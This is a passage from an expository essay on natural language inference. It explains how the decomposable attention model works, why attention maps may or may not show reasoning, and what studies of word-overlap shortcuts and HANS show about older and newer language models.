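The best argument for treating the maps as evidence of reasoning is that entailment can often be decided mostly by aligning words. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which Bob "cannot sleep" because of thunder and lightning outside. The full premise is complicated, but matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to conclude that Bob is awake, and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to reject the claim that it is sunny outside.

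Their model has no LSTM. It starts from a separate vector for each word, **a**ᵢ in the premise and **b**ⱼ in the hypothesis, and has three steps:

1. Attend. Score every pair of words, *e*ᵢⱼ = *F*(**a**ᵢ) · *F*(**b**ⱼ). Softmax turns the scores into weights, which give each word a weighted average of the other sentence's words. Call these averages **β**ᵢ for premise words and **α**ⱼ for hypothesis words.
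2. Compare. Combine each word with its average: **u**ᵢ = *G*(**a**ᵢ, **β**ᵢ) and **v**ⱼ = *G*(**b**ⱼ, **α**ⱼ).
3. Aggregate. Add up the comparisons for each sentence and choose the label from *H*(Σ**u**ᵢ, Σ**v**ⱼ).

*F*, *G* and *H* are small neural networks. The model scored 86.3% on SNLI, slightly more than the match-LSTM, with about a fifth as many parameters. A second version, which first gives each word some information from other words in the same sentence, scored 86.8%. Much of SNLI can evidently be solved without using word order.

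This design removes one of the main objections to the 2015 maps. No hidden state lets a summary of either sentence bypass the attention step, so the classifier receives only the sums of the word comparisons. Two words in different sentences can therefore jointly affect the label only through these comparisons. In the basic version, each weight also refers to a single word, because no word's vector contains information about its neighbors.

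But the design doesn't guarantee that the model uses the matches. *G* receives both the word and a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, so it could learn to favor contradiction whenever the word is "nobody", regardless of the average. Gururangan and colleagues trained a version of this model without the premise, and it did about as well as their other hypothesis-only classifiers. The attention map also doesn't show the comparison vectors, which determine whether a match counts for or against entailment.

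The basic model's design prevents it from distinguishing the two premises about the doctor and the actor, however well it is trained. The premises contain the same words, so the model computes the same scores, averages and comparisons for both. The sums in step 3 are therefore identical, and both pairs get the same label. Even with the HANS-like training pairs added, the model scored only 26% on rearranged sentences without entailment.

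Parikh and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in SNLI itself. For the premise "A band playing with fans watching" and the hypothesis "A band watches the fans play", both versions of their model wrongly chose entailment, as did the match-LSTM, which processes words in order. In another pair, a woman's eyes are closed in the premise and open in the hypothesis, and all three models again chose entailment. The rest of the sentence matched well, and the models missed the contradiction about her eyes, which doesn't depend on word order.

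### Shortcuts in newer models and data

Older and smaller models still mistake word overlap for entailment. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, trained in the usual way, scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed HANS pairs with rearranged words. Training it to rely less on shortcuts raised the second figure to 54.3%, though the result varied widely between runs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, scored 52.3% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

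In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models on several entailment datasets, including HANS. Accuracy was poor without worked examples in the prompt but rose sharply with a few, and it was generally higher for larger models. They also examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had supposedly got wrong, and found some room for disagreement about the correct label in every one. Word overlap may still matter for harder material. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), language models tended to be less accurate on metaphor datasets where the two sentences shared fewer words, but this is only a correlation, and sentence length varied along with overlap. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well handle passive verbs correctly.

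Using language models to write the hypotheses hasn't removed the artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The classifier hadn't trained on GPT-4's sentences, so GPT-4 must have produced many of the same clues as SNLI's workers. Filtering can make word overlap less predictive of the label. On the Southeast Asian dataset *SEA-NLI* (2026), a rule that guessed labels from overlap alone had an F1 score of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard set afterwards.

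Attention in newer models can also capture who did what to whom, which the 2015 maps left out. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that kept the meaning and an active version that swapped the two people. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the overall sentence vectors reflected grammatical form more than who had saved whom. But some attention heads reliably distinguished the person acting from the person acted upon, in both active and passive sentences. A map from such a head could separate the two premises about the doctor and the actor, but researchers would still have to intervene on the head to find out whether the model used that information to choose its label.
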